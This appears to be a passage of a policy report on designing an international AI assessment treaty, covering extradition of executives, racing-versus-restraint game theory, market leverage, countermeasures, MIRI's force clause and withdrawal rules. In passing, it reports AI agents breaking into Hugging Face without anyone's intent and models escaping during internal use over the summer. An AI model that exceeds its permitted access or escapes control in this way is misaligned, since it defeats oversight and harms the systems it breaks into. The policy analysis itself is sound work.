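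Around 2000, the Harvard Sussex Program, led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson and the British researcher Julian Perry Robinson, drafted a convention that would have made it an international crime to develop, produce or use biological or chemical weapons. It would have applied to political leaders and officials as well as private suppliers. Each party would have had to extradite or prosecute any suspect it found, whatever the suspect's nationality. Governments have never adopted the convention, so an AI treaty with an extradition clause would require them to accept an obligation for AI that they have declined to accept for these weapons.

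The UN Convention against Cybercrime is the newest model. It makes intentional hacking and several related acts crimes, and allows extradition where both states punish the conduct. A state must submit the case to prosecutors if it refuses extradition solely because the suspect is its national, so the duty is narrower than the one for hijackers. Seventy-two states signed the treaty when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and was still far short of forty in the months after the ceremony.

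Even if it were in force, the cybercrime convention would not remove the need for a separate AI offence. The convention requires intent, and when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there was no sign that anyone at the company wanted them to, so a prosecution would probably fail. Human rights groups and technology companies have complained that governments could use the convention against journalists and security researchers, and an AI treaty would face the same criticism.

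| Instrument | Duty to pass criminal laws | Duty to extradite or prosecute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | None | None | In force since 1970 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, including for nationals abroad | None; legal assistance only | In force since 1997 |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | National prohibitions, with enforcement | None | Binding since 2004 |
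| Nuclear material convention | Yes | Yes | In force since 1987 |
| Nuclear terrorism convention | Yes | Yes | In force since 2007 |
| OECD bribery convention | Yes | Extradition, with prosecution if the refusal is based on nationality | In force since 1999 |
| Harvard Sussex draft | Yes | Yes | Never adopted |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Yes | Extradition, with prosecution if the refusal is based on nationality | Adopted in 2024; takes effect after 40 ratifications |

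### What the AI drafts provide

No published proposal for an AI treaty appears to contain an extradition clause. In Miotti's draft, states would prohibit dangerous systems, investigate "credible threats" and take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty. The draft creates no criminal offence and does not say what should happen to anyone an investigation finds responsible.

The draft on If Anyone Builds It goes a little further. Article IX would require each state to empower an agency to penalise domestic researchers and organisations for restricted research, and to pass whatever statutes the agency needs. The penalties must fit the severity of the violation and be large enough to deter it. The article does not require criminal penalties, so a state could comply with fines alone, and fines would not support extradition.

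The same draft could block some extraditions. Suppose an engineer sends the international agency proof of a hidden training run, then flees abroad, and her government charges her with stealing trade secrets. Article X counts criminal action against a whistleblower as retaliation, so a state sheltering her under the draft's asylum rule would have to refuse a request for her return. But an executive who had taken part in the hidden run might also bring documents and claim to be a whistleblower. A treaty with both clauses would need a rule for such cases, perhaps one that protects him for the disclosure but not for his earlier crimes.

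### Why states refuse extradition

Double criminality, the rule that the act must be a crime in both states, was central to the case of Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei. Canadian police arrested her in December 2018 at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran, which put the bank at risk of breaching American sanctions. Her lawyers argued that Canada had no such sanctions, so her conduct could not have been a crime there. In May 2020 a British Columbia judge ruled against her because the essence of the charge was fraud, which is also a crime in Canada.

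By the same reasoning, an executive who told a bank that an untested model had passed its assessment might be extradited for fraud from a country with no AI law. If she had deployed the model without lying, extradition would require deploying an unassessed model to be a crime in both countries. A treaty can provide that shared offence, but only if the parties keep the same definition of a covered system. If one party had lowered its threshold and another had not, concealing a training run that fell between the two thresholds would be a crime only in the country with the lower one.

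Many states refuse to extradite their own nationals. China's extradition law forbids it, and Germany's constitution allows it only to other EU members and international courts. The United States and Britain extradite their own citizens, but the United States generally needs a bilateral treaty to do so, and it has none with China. The United States might therefore be unable to extradite an American developer from Beijing, or China a Chinese developer from California, unless the AI treaty itself served as the legal basis and American practice changed to allow it.

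Libya relied on this refusal after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people in December 1988. In 1991 the United States and Britain charged two Libyans and demanded that Libya hand them over. Libya replied that it did not extradite its nationals and that the 1971 convention on aircraft sabotage let it prosecute them itself. Libya had a good argument under the convention's text, but the Americans and British did not trust a Libyan court to try Libyan intelligence agents. In March 1992 the Security Council imposed sanctions to force Libya to surrender the two men.

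Libya asked the International Court of Justice for protection, but the Court declined to order interim measures because UN members' duty to obey the Security Council appeared to override the convention. Libya handed over the two men only in April 1999, after Britain and the United States had agreed to a trial before Scottish judges in the Netherlands. The judges convicted one and acquitted the other. A neutral court could be useful in AI cases too, but the sanctions that helped bring about this trial would not be available against a permanent member of the Council, or a country it chose to protect, because that member could veto them.

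Under the political-offence exception, a state can refuse to extradite somebody wanted for acts such as treason or rebellion. An executive wanted for running a secret AI project might invoke it if her government had encouraged the project as a matter of national survival. The nuclear terrorism convention removes the exception for the crimes it covers, but a state can still refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request was made to punish somebody for their race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinion. Drafters of an AI treaty could copy both rules.

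Immunity protects some officials. In 2002 the International Court of Justice held that Belgium had acted unlawfully by issuing an arrest warrant for the Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister while he was in office. Heads of state and government have the same protection. A lower official, such as the director of a government AI laboratory, could argue that she acted for the state and that a foreign court may not judge the state's acts. Unless the treaty expressly removed that defence, extradition would mainly affect people in private companies. A state that ran a secret project would still be answerable to the other parties.

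Human rights law sets further limits. In 1989 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could not send Jens Soering, a German accused of murder, to Virginia if he might spend years on death row. Britain surrendered him after American officials promised that he would not face the death penalty. Such promises may not always be enough. In *Liu v. Poland* (2022), the court found that extradition to China would expose a Taiwanese man wanted for telecoms fraud to a real risk of ill-treatment, because of credible reports of torture in Chinese detention generally. The 46 members of the Council of Europe would therefore find it very hard to send an AI executive to China, though they could prosecute her themselves.

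### One executive and three states

Suppose a national of state A runs a company in state B. The company trains a covered system there, conceals the training run and sells access to the system without an assessment. When she changes planes in state C, police arrest her at B's request. All three states are parties to a treaty with the full extradite-or-prosecute duty.

State C would first detain her provisionally and inform A and B. Time limits on this detention vary. Under the European Convention on Extradition, if no full request had arrived, C could release her after 18 days and would have to release her after 40. State B would send an account of the facts, the text of its law, and whatever evidence C's courts require. A judge in C would then check that both states punish the conduct and that no human rights bar applies. In many countries, a minister would make the final decision.

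Suppose a national of State A is accused of violating the treaty through a project in State B, and is now in State C. B could request her extradition, and so could A, since it has jurisdiction over its nationals. The treaty should tell C how to choose. B normally has the stronger claim because the servers, records and witnesses are there. But if B's government had secretly approved the project, it might request her only to protect her, then drop the charges. C would need a right to ask how B planned to pursue the case, and to prefer A if the answer was unconvincing.

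If C refused both requests, its own prosecutors would have to consider the case. They might find it very difficult, because they would have to prove what happened in a foreign data centre, perhaps without the help of the government there. They could use the international body's register to show that nobody had declared the model, and former employees could testify about who gave the orders. But without the company's training logs, they might not be able to prove that the system was large enough for the treaty to cover.

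State C might also do nothing, as Senegal did for years with Hissène Habré. Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990 and fled to Senegal after his overthrow. Victims filed complaints there in 2000, but Senegal's courts had no jurisdiction over torture abroad because parliament had never passed the necessary law. Belgium asked for his extradition in 2005 and sued Senegal in 2009.

In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), the International Court of Justice ruled that Senegal had breached the UN torture convention and had to submit the case to its prosecutors without further delay if it did not extradite Habré. The Court explained that the convention obliges a state to prosecute but gives it the option of extraditing instead. Neither Senegal's own law nor its lack of money excused the breach. Belgium did not have to show any special injury, because every party has an interest in seeing the others comply. Senegal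 then set up a special court with the African Union, which sentenced Habré to life in prison in 2016.

Under the ruling, A, B or any other party might be able to sue state C if it let the executive go. But Belgium could sue only because the torture convention gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes, and states may opt out of that clause, as the United States and China have. The Court also held that the duty to prosecute did not cover acts from before the convention bound Senegal. Under the same rule, an AI treaty would not normally oblige states to prosecute people for systems they deployed before it took effect.

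The case becomes much weaker if one of the states has not joined. If B is outside the treaty, the executive may have broken no law where she worked, though A could still prosecute her as its national. If A and B are both outside, C would be prosecuting a foreigner for something that was lawful in her own country and in the country where she did it. Governments tolerate such prosecutions for hijacking and torture, but few would tolerate them for a missed assessment. Companies would have good reason to hire and build in countries that stayed out.

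### An international court

States could send the executive to an international court instead. Pearce suggests that people designing AI treaties should study the International Criminal Court (ICC), because most arms control bodies deal with governments while AI development is largely private. He thinks they could borrow its principle of complementarity, under which the court acts only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute genuinely. In the three-state case, this would let the court step in if B's prosecution were a sham. He also recommends the ICC's detailed rules on cooperation, since data centres, developers and companies may be in different countries.

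Pearce acknowledges the weaknesses of this approach. The ICC tries only people, whereas companies would be the main subjects of an AI treaty. The crimes it now tries, such as genocide, are far graver than exceeding a limit on AI development, and he thinks states would be unlikely to put AI offences before an international criminal court. The ICC also has no police. Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, when he visited in September 2024, despite the court's warrant for him. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the ICC, so the court would be unlikely to try their executives.

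### Deterrence and bargaining chips

An extradition clause could influence people who never go to prison, because an executive with an international career can't easily stay in one country. If each foreign trip carried a 5% chance of arrest, ten trips would carry a chance of

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The 5% figure is only an illustration, but research on ordinary crime suggests that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

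The Volkswagen emissions case shows how this works for corporate offences. Oliver Schmidt, a German manager who had helped mislead American regulators about the company's diesel cars, went on holiday to Florida. Police arrested him at Miami airport in January 2017 as he was about to fly home, and a judge later sentenced him to seven years in prison. American prosecutors also charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he stayed in Germany, which would not extradite him. German prosecutors brought their own case, and his trial opened only in September 2024. The threat of arrest restricts where a suspect can travel, though Schmidt's trip suggests that people can underestimate it.

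The clause could also let governments use executives as leverage in negotiations. Nine days after Meng's arrest in Vancouver, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. President Trump told Reuters that he would intervene in her case if it helped him get a trade deal with China. Meng spent nearly three years on bail before American prosecutors agreed to defer the charges in September 2021. She flew home, and China released the two Canadians within hours. Canada had followed its extradition law but suffered badly from a dispute between two larger countries.

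Governments would be even more tempted to abuse extradition in AI cases, because arresting a rival company's chief scientist could delay its next model. Drafters could reduce the risk by requiring technical experts from the international body to confirm, before any extradition request, that the treaty covered the system and that no valid assessment existed. Many extradition treaties also contain a rule of specialty, under which the requesting state may try the suspect only for the offence named in its request. This rule would stop a government from having an executive extradited over a missing assessment and then charging her with espionage. Time limits on extradition proceedings would also help, since a case can take up years of a suspect's life without ever going to trial.

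These precautions would slow extradition and give guilty people more chances to escape, but without them few governments with large AI companies would ratify the clause. Extradition would probably work best against someone who had deceived her own government, which would then have a reason to help. An executive who deployed an unassessed system with her government's approval could stay safely at home, and the other parties to the treaty would have to take up the matter with that government.

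## What would make states join, comply and stay?

A government that lets one of its own companies deploy an untested system usually wants that company to get ahead. It would join and comply with an assessment treaty only if it expected to do better under shared rules than in a race.

### Racing and restraint as a game

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and restraint, which means keeping new systems out of use until somebody has assessed them. The table gives illustrative scores, with the American score first.

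| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so both race and score 1 when each could have scored 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies it to the race for human-level AI. Exame's *Ninguém freia sozinho* (2026) applies it to companies, since one that slows down alone loses customers, staff and capital, perhaps permanently.

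Now suppose racing alone scores 2 instead of 4, because a rushed system might escape control. Each country then does best by doing whatever the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Fortune (2026) published an argument that AI competition is closer to a stag hunt than a race, partly because mistrust could lead to dangerous mistakes that neither country wants.

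In a stag hunt, a government's choice depends on how far it trusts the other. If the United States thinks China will restrain with probability *q*, restraint scores 3*q* on average and racing scores 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Restraint is better when

3*q* > 1 + *q*, or *q* > 1/2.

If being left behind would be a disaster, scored at −2 instead of 0, *q* has to exceed 3/4. The governments that most fear being left behind therefore need the most reassurance.

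Governments also choose more than once, which can make restraint stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose they choose every month, value next month's score at 90% of this month's, and would both race permanently once either caught the other cheating. A cheat who escapes notice for *n* months scores 4 a month until then and 1 a month afterwards. Cheating doesn't pay if

0.9ⁿ ≥ (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 1) = 1/3,

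which is true for up to ten months. If racing alone were worth 10 a month, the right-hand side would be 7/9 and inspectors would have to catch the cheat within two months. If the lead were decisive, so that the loser could never catch up or retaliate, the threat of racing later would deter nobody. Inspectors would have to find the violation before the cheat had finished.

### Martin and Kelly's case for restraint

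Martin and Kelly argued in November 2026 that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Given the scores above, that is true if the countries are in a stag hunt or if each would catch the other quickly, but not if either government expects a decisive lead and believes it can control what it builds.

Public statements suggest that the US and Chinese governments both place a high value on leading in AI. War on the Rocks quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins", and cites a line in China's latest five-year plan about seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. The incidents of summer 2026 may have made a lead in untested systems look less attractive, but neither government has said so.

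An argument about what is rational for a state also assumes that the state acts as a single player. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other and with Chinese companies, so the American government would have to restrain all three by law. Officials may also disagree about the danger, or expect to leave office before it arrives.

The size of the AI gap between the United States and China also matters. An article in Lawfare argues that the closer a race for powerful military technology is, the more sense a truce makes, because both sides could then get the technology at about the same time and keep the balance of power. A large gap makes a truce harder because the leader expects to win and the follower doesn't want to freeze its disadvantage. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) contends that China will never accept a deal that puts it permanently in second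 place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

An assessment duty has an advantage over a compute cap here because it doesn't hold competitors in their current positions. A Chinese company could still overtake an American one, provided assessors had examined its systems too.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the United States nor China signed the Call for Control, and they have so far preferred to deal with each other. When President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the American account announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese account, also quoted by War on the Rocks, said the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse. It added that AI must stay under human control. The White House said the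 dialogue would be held by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a summit in Shenzhen the following week would advance the US-China dialogue on AI. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Press reports of the summit describe no separate session of the dialogue and no exchange of testing methods, though officials may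 have met privately.

The summit did produce an understanding on military AI. Bessent announced the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement after the talks mentioned it (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding also concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not require either country to test anything.

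On the same trip, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Three days before the summit, his Commerce Department had restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and the Chinese government objected. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

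American specialists disagree about what the talks should seek. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* questions that approach. Exchanging testing methods would be a sensible first step, since neither country's institute can rely on the other's results without knowing how they were produced.

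At home, the Trump administration relies partly on the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. No other government is a party to it, so China or Germany could not complain of a breach or demand a report. The accord could make a treaty slightly easier, because companies that already use outside auditors would have less to change, but it gives opponents a reason to call a treaty unnecessary. A president who wanted a treaty would still need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, unless Congress approved it as ordinary legislation.

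### Would a treaty cost the United States its lead?

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) say the United States should talk to other governments about AI safety but accept no binding limits. They argue that American leadership in AI protects liberal democracies, and that rivals would use any American restraint to catch up or pull ahead. They expect states to cheat when their security is at stake. Monitoring would need deep access to models, data and code, which they think governments and companies are very unlikely to grant.

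They also doubt that countries could agree on what a "safe" or "aligned" system is, when people within one country can't. A shared standard might restrict speech that the American constitution protects. These objections are strong against a treaty that judges a chatbot's opinions, but much weaker against a test of whether a model can break into a network, because American and Chinese engineers would agree on whether a break-in had succeeded.

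The Soviet biological weapons programme supports their point about cheating. But the United States need not stay bound by a treaty while its rival ignores the rules, because a party can suspend its own duties in response to a serious breach. Detecting the breach in time is harder. In January 2025 they were also confident that AI was unlikely to lead to new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. That now looks less justified, at least for biology, because OpenAI has since begun treating its own models as capable of helping novices create known biological threats.

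Whether the United States would lose its lead depends at least partly on how long the lead is and how much delay a treaty would add. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lead at six and a half months. It quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, who put it at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". If a treaty required a 30-day assessment before each release, and American laboratories kept developing new models in the meantime, each model would come out a month later than it otherwise would, but the delays would not accumulate from one model to the next.

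Delaying American models for assessment might hardly change the gap between American and Chinese AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese laboratories advance partly by following American ones, for example by training on their models' answers. If American companies held each model back for six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' fewer new models to learn from. The article estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of about seven.

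The estimate starts from computing power. American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much as Chinese ones, which, judging by past trends, should give them a lead of about 13 months. Training on American models' answers then recovers about half of it:

13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months.

ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence for the second figure is scarce, and the figure may be changing. Anthropic says its new defences appear to have cut the data that others harvest from its models by 90 to 99%. If those defences last, delaying a release would deny Chinese companies less, although they would find it harder to keep up.

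The argument is strongest for delays in public release. If the treaty also covered internal use, American laboratories would have to wait before using a new model in their own research, while Chinese laboratories outside the treaty would not. That wait could slow the development of later American models. Critics therefore have a stronger case against a strict rule for internal use than against one for release, although the summer's escapes make internal use the more urgent danger.

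ChinaTalk concludes that the United States might regulate its own companies without an agreement with China. If so, American officials have less reason to fear joining a treaty first, but also less reason to make concessions to get one. A purely American law would not get Chinese systems assessed.

### States without frontier developers

Most countries have no company that could train a covered system, and many of their governments worry more about access to AI than about losing a race. In July Xi warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran. He urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing nations. He later proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. This suits China, whose developers publish most of their best models for free. But a clinic in Nairobi that runs one of those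 models would still have to wait for the next version, or go without it, if an assessment delayed or stopped its release. The clinic would have had no part in choosing the tests, and Kenya has no frontier developer to gain from higher sales.

Kenya would gain some protection from the treaty, since hackers using a powerful model can attack any country, but its government might reasonably want more. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Many of these states complain that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise. If an AI treaty let a few countries go on building frontier systems while the rest took on new paperwork, it would offer the rest even less than the NPT does.

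The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits. In 1990 its parties also agreed that richer countries would pay into a fund to cover developing countries' costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. An AI treaty could similarly pay for evaluators in poorer countries, give them a vote on test standards and guarantee them access to approved models on ordinary commercial terms.

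The draft on If Anyone Builds It relies more on pressure. Only parties could own AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The international agency would normally approve chip sales between parties and refuse sales to outsiders. That would give nearly every government a reason to join. But a state that joined to keep its data centres running might see the treaty as a cartel of chip-making countries, and governments that resent a treaty tend to enforce it poorly.

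### Middle powers and their markets

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose using access to customers, rather than chips, as leverage. Middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members would open their combined markets only to companies that accept testing and audits. According to PYMNTS, LaForge and Orr also want these governments to pool money for safety institutes, share testing facilities and agree on red lines. They see an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 as an occasion for a coordinated plan.

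The commercial incentive could be strong. Suppose a developer sells $40 billion of services a year, a quarter of it in these countries. Delaying a new model there for 30 days would cost at most

$10 billion × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ $0.8 billion,

and probably much less, because most customers would keep paying for the older model. Leaving those markets would cost $10 billion every year. The company would almost certainly accept the test. Having paid for it, the company would have little reason not to use the results elsewhere.

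A single country has much less power over AI companies than a coalition does. McBride and Thierer point out that many AI companies have refused to release models to European consumers because of EU rules. A company could more easily withhold a model from Brazil alone than from Brazil, Japan and the EU together. But each member of the coalition would be tempted to let a popular model in early, especially if its businesses were losing customers to competitors that already had it. The members would face a smaller version of the American and Chinese dilemma, and would need a rule against granting exemptions separately.

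The American government could also retaliate by imposing tariffs or withholding the models. In June it barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. Many of these countries depend on American cloud services, so they might back down first. Their legal position would be stronger if they applied the same tests to their own developers, since trade law restricts most strictly the rules that favour domestic companies.

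The rule would be weaker for models with published weights. Governments could bar cloud companies and public agencies from running an unassessed model, but a determined user could still download it. LaForge and Orr's plan is still the most practical starting point of the proposals, because it does not need a US Senate vote or China's approval. Covering secret projects, military systems and internal use would require a treaty that the United States and China had joined.

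### What other states could do about a breach

If a party to the treaty let a company deploy a covered system without an assessment, other parties would normally first ask for an explanation. Under Article XI of the If Anyone Builds It draft, the accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and reply within five days. If the reply doesn't settle the matter, the agency's council can investigate. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the use of force.

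If a state missed an assessment, losing privileges would probably have more effect on it than a formal reprimand. The other parties could stop recognising its test certificates, so its companies would have to repeat the tests in every market. They could also exclude it from votes and shared test results. Syria hardly seemed to care when it lost its vote in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, but a country that exports AI services would care if other states stopped recognising its certificates.

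The other parties could also suspend their obligations. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this after a material breach, which usually means violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any party may suspend its performance altogether. This right would be the legal basis for a threat to resume racing. But suspension would be an odd way to enforce safety tests, since a government that let its companies deploy untested systems would put its own citizens at risk.

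Trade measures avoid that problem. A government can always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as ending voluntary aid. It may also lawfully respond to a violation with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise break an obligation it owes to the violator. In 1978, for example, France blocked Pan Am flights to Paris that moved passengers to a smaller aircraft in London. The United States responded by moving to bar some Air France flights to Los Angeles, and an arbitration tribunal held that it was entitled to do so.

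The UN's International Law Commission set out the main conditions for countermeasures in 2001. The injured state must first ask the violator to comply. Its response must be proportionate and, where possible, reversible. It may not involve force, and it must stop when the breach stops. Lawyers still dispute whether states that have suffered no particular injury may take countermeasures. This matters for AI because an unassessed system may threaten everyone before it has done any harm. Drafters could settle the question by listing the permitted trade measures in the treaty.

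The UN Security Council can order every state to impose sanctions, and it can authorise force. It needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Four of those countries are home to well-known AI developers: OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Mistral. The Council would be most useful against a small country that hosted a rogue project. If one of the leading AI powers broke the treaty, it could veto Council action, so the others would have to impose sanctions under their own laws, as the EU and the United States did against Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

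### MIRI's force clause and the UN Charter

Article XII of the If Anyone Builds It draft would allow parties to use force to stop superintelligence. A party with credible evidence that anyone was developing it, or was about to, could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It could do so even against countries that had never joined the treaty.

The article calls these "Protective Actions" and describes them as a last resort. Except in an emergency, a party should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended. Other parties promise not to retaliate. The agency's council reviews the action only afterwards, so one government could decide on its own to attack.

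The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, except when the Security Council authorises it or, under Article 51, in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The draft relies on Article 51 and claims that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive action. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but training a model is not an armed attack, and perhaps nobody intends one. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor and argued that it was preventing a future nuclear attack. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a violation of the Charter.

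A treaty can't simply create a new exception to the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, because Article 103 gives the Charter priority over conflicting agreements. Parties could argue that they had consented in advance to force on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty similarly lets the Union intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But a government might withdraw its consent just before an attack, and a country outside the treaty would never have consented.

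The clause could even invalidate the whole treaty. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, meaning a rule that states may not set aside by agreement. Most lawyers consider the ban on aggression such a norm. Article 44 does not let the parties remove the offending clause and keep the rest, so a government that wanted to escape its duties could argue that none of them had ever been valid.

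MIRI's best answer is that a government that knew a project was about to kill everyone would hardly wait for an armed attack. But that government would probably act whatever the treaty said, and the clause would also cover far weaker cases. The draft treats anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation as seeking superintelligence, so the clause could cover a secret training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the size of many existing models. If the run were in China, an American attack on it might start a nuclear war. A treaty on pre-deployment assessment doesn't need such a clause, and most governments would find it easier to ratify without one.

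### Entry into force and withdrawal

Drafters also have to decide how many states must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, and how easily a state can leave. Existing treaties differ widely.

| Treaty | When it takes effect | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | After ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
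| Chemical Weapons Convention | 180 days after the 65th ratification | 90 days' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 180 days after all 44 named states have ratified | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Montreal Protocol | After 11 ratifications, from parties with two-thirds of world consumption | One year's notice, after four years under its limits |
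| If Anyone Builds It draft | No article on this | 12 months' notice, citing extraordinary events, and surrender of AI chip clusters |

The test-ban treaty's rule is the one to avoid. In 1996 its negotiators named 44 states that had taken part in the talks and had nuclear reactors, so that no country able to build a bomb could stay outside. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but not all of the 44. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. If each of 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would do so is only

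0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 10%.

States also know that threatening to refuse can win them concessions. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States, with about 36%, refused to join, the protocol could not take effect without Russia's 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, months after the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

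A similar rule based on computing power would work badly for AI. If American laboratories have 16 times as much as Chinese ones, they hold about 94% of the two countries' combined total. Requiring ratification by states that together hold half of the world's AI compute would therefore probably give the United States a veto and make China's ratification unnecessary.

The NPT began without France and China, two of the five nuclear powers it recognised, which joined only in 1992. An AI treaty could start with perhaps 20 ratifications and bring in the United States and China later. States that feared binding themselves alone could postpone the most burdensome duties, such as limits on internal use, until both had joined. Another solution comes from the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America, which set demanding conditions for entry into force but let any state waive them for itself.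 Most did so without waiting for the rest.

A party to a treaty may decide that staying has become too dangerous. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the convention banning anti-personnel landmines. They feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined the convention. A similar fear could break up an AI treaty if a powerful country outside it moved ahead.

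A long notice period gives other governments time to persuade a state to stay, or to prepare for its departure. The NPT's three-month period offered little protection in North Korea's case. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in 1993, one day before the period ended, then claimed in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Three months would also be short for an AI treaty, because a state could assemble its chips and data during that time and begin a large training run on the day its withdrawal took effect.

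Article XV of the If Anyone Builds It draft sets a 12-month withdrawal period and requires a departing state to hand its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment over to control that the agency approves, or make them permanently unusable. The state would remain open to attack under Article XII. The United States could leave lawfully only by giving up most of its AI industry. A government that wanted to leave because it suspected a rival of cheating would have to give up its means of catching up, so it would probably break the treaty or refuse to join in the first place.

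A milder clause could keep the 12 months but let the state keep its chips. The state would have to explain to the other parties why it was leaving and allow inspections until it left. Its companies would then lose the benefit of its test certificates, and other parties could still prosecute people for offences committed before it left.
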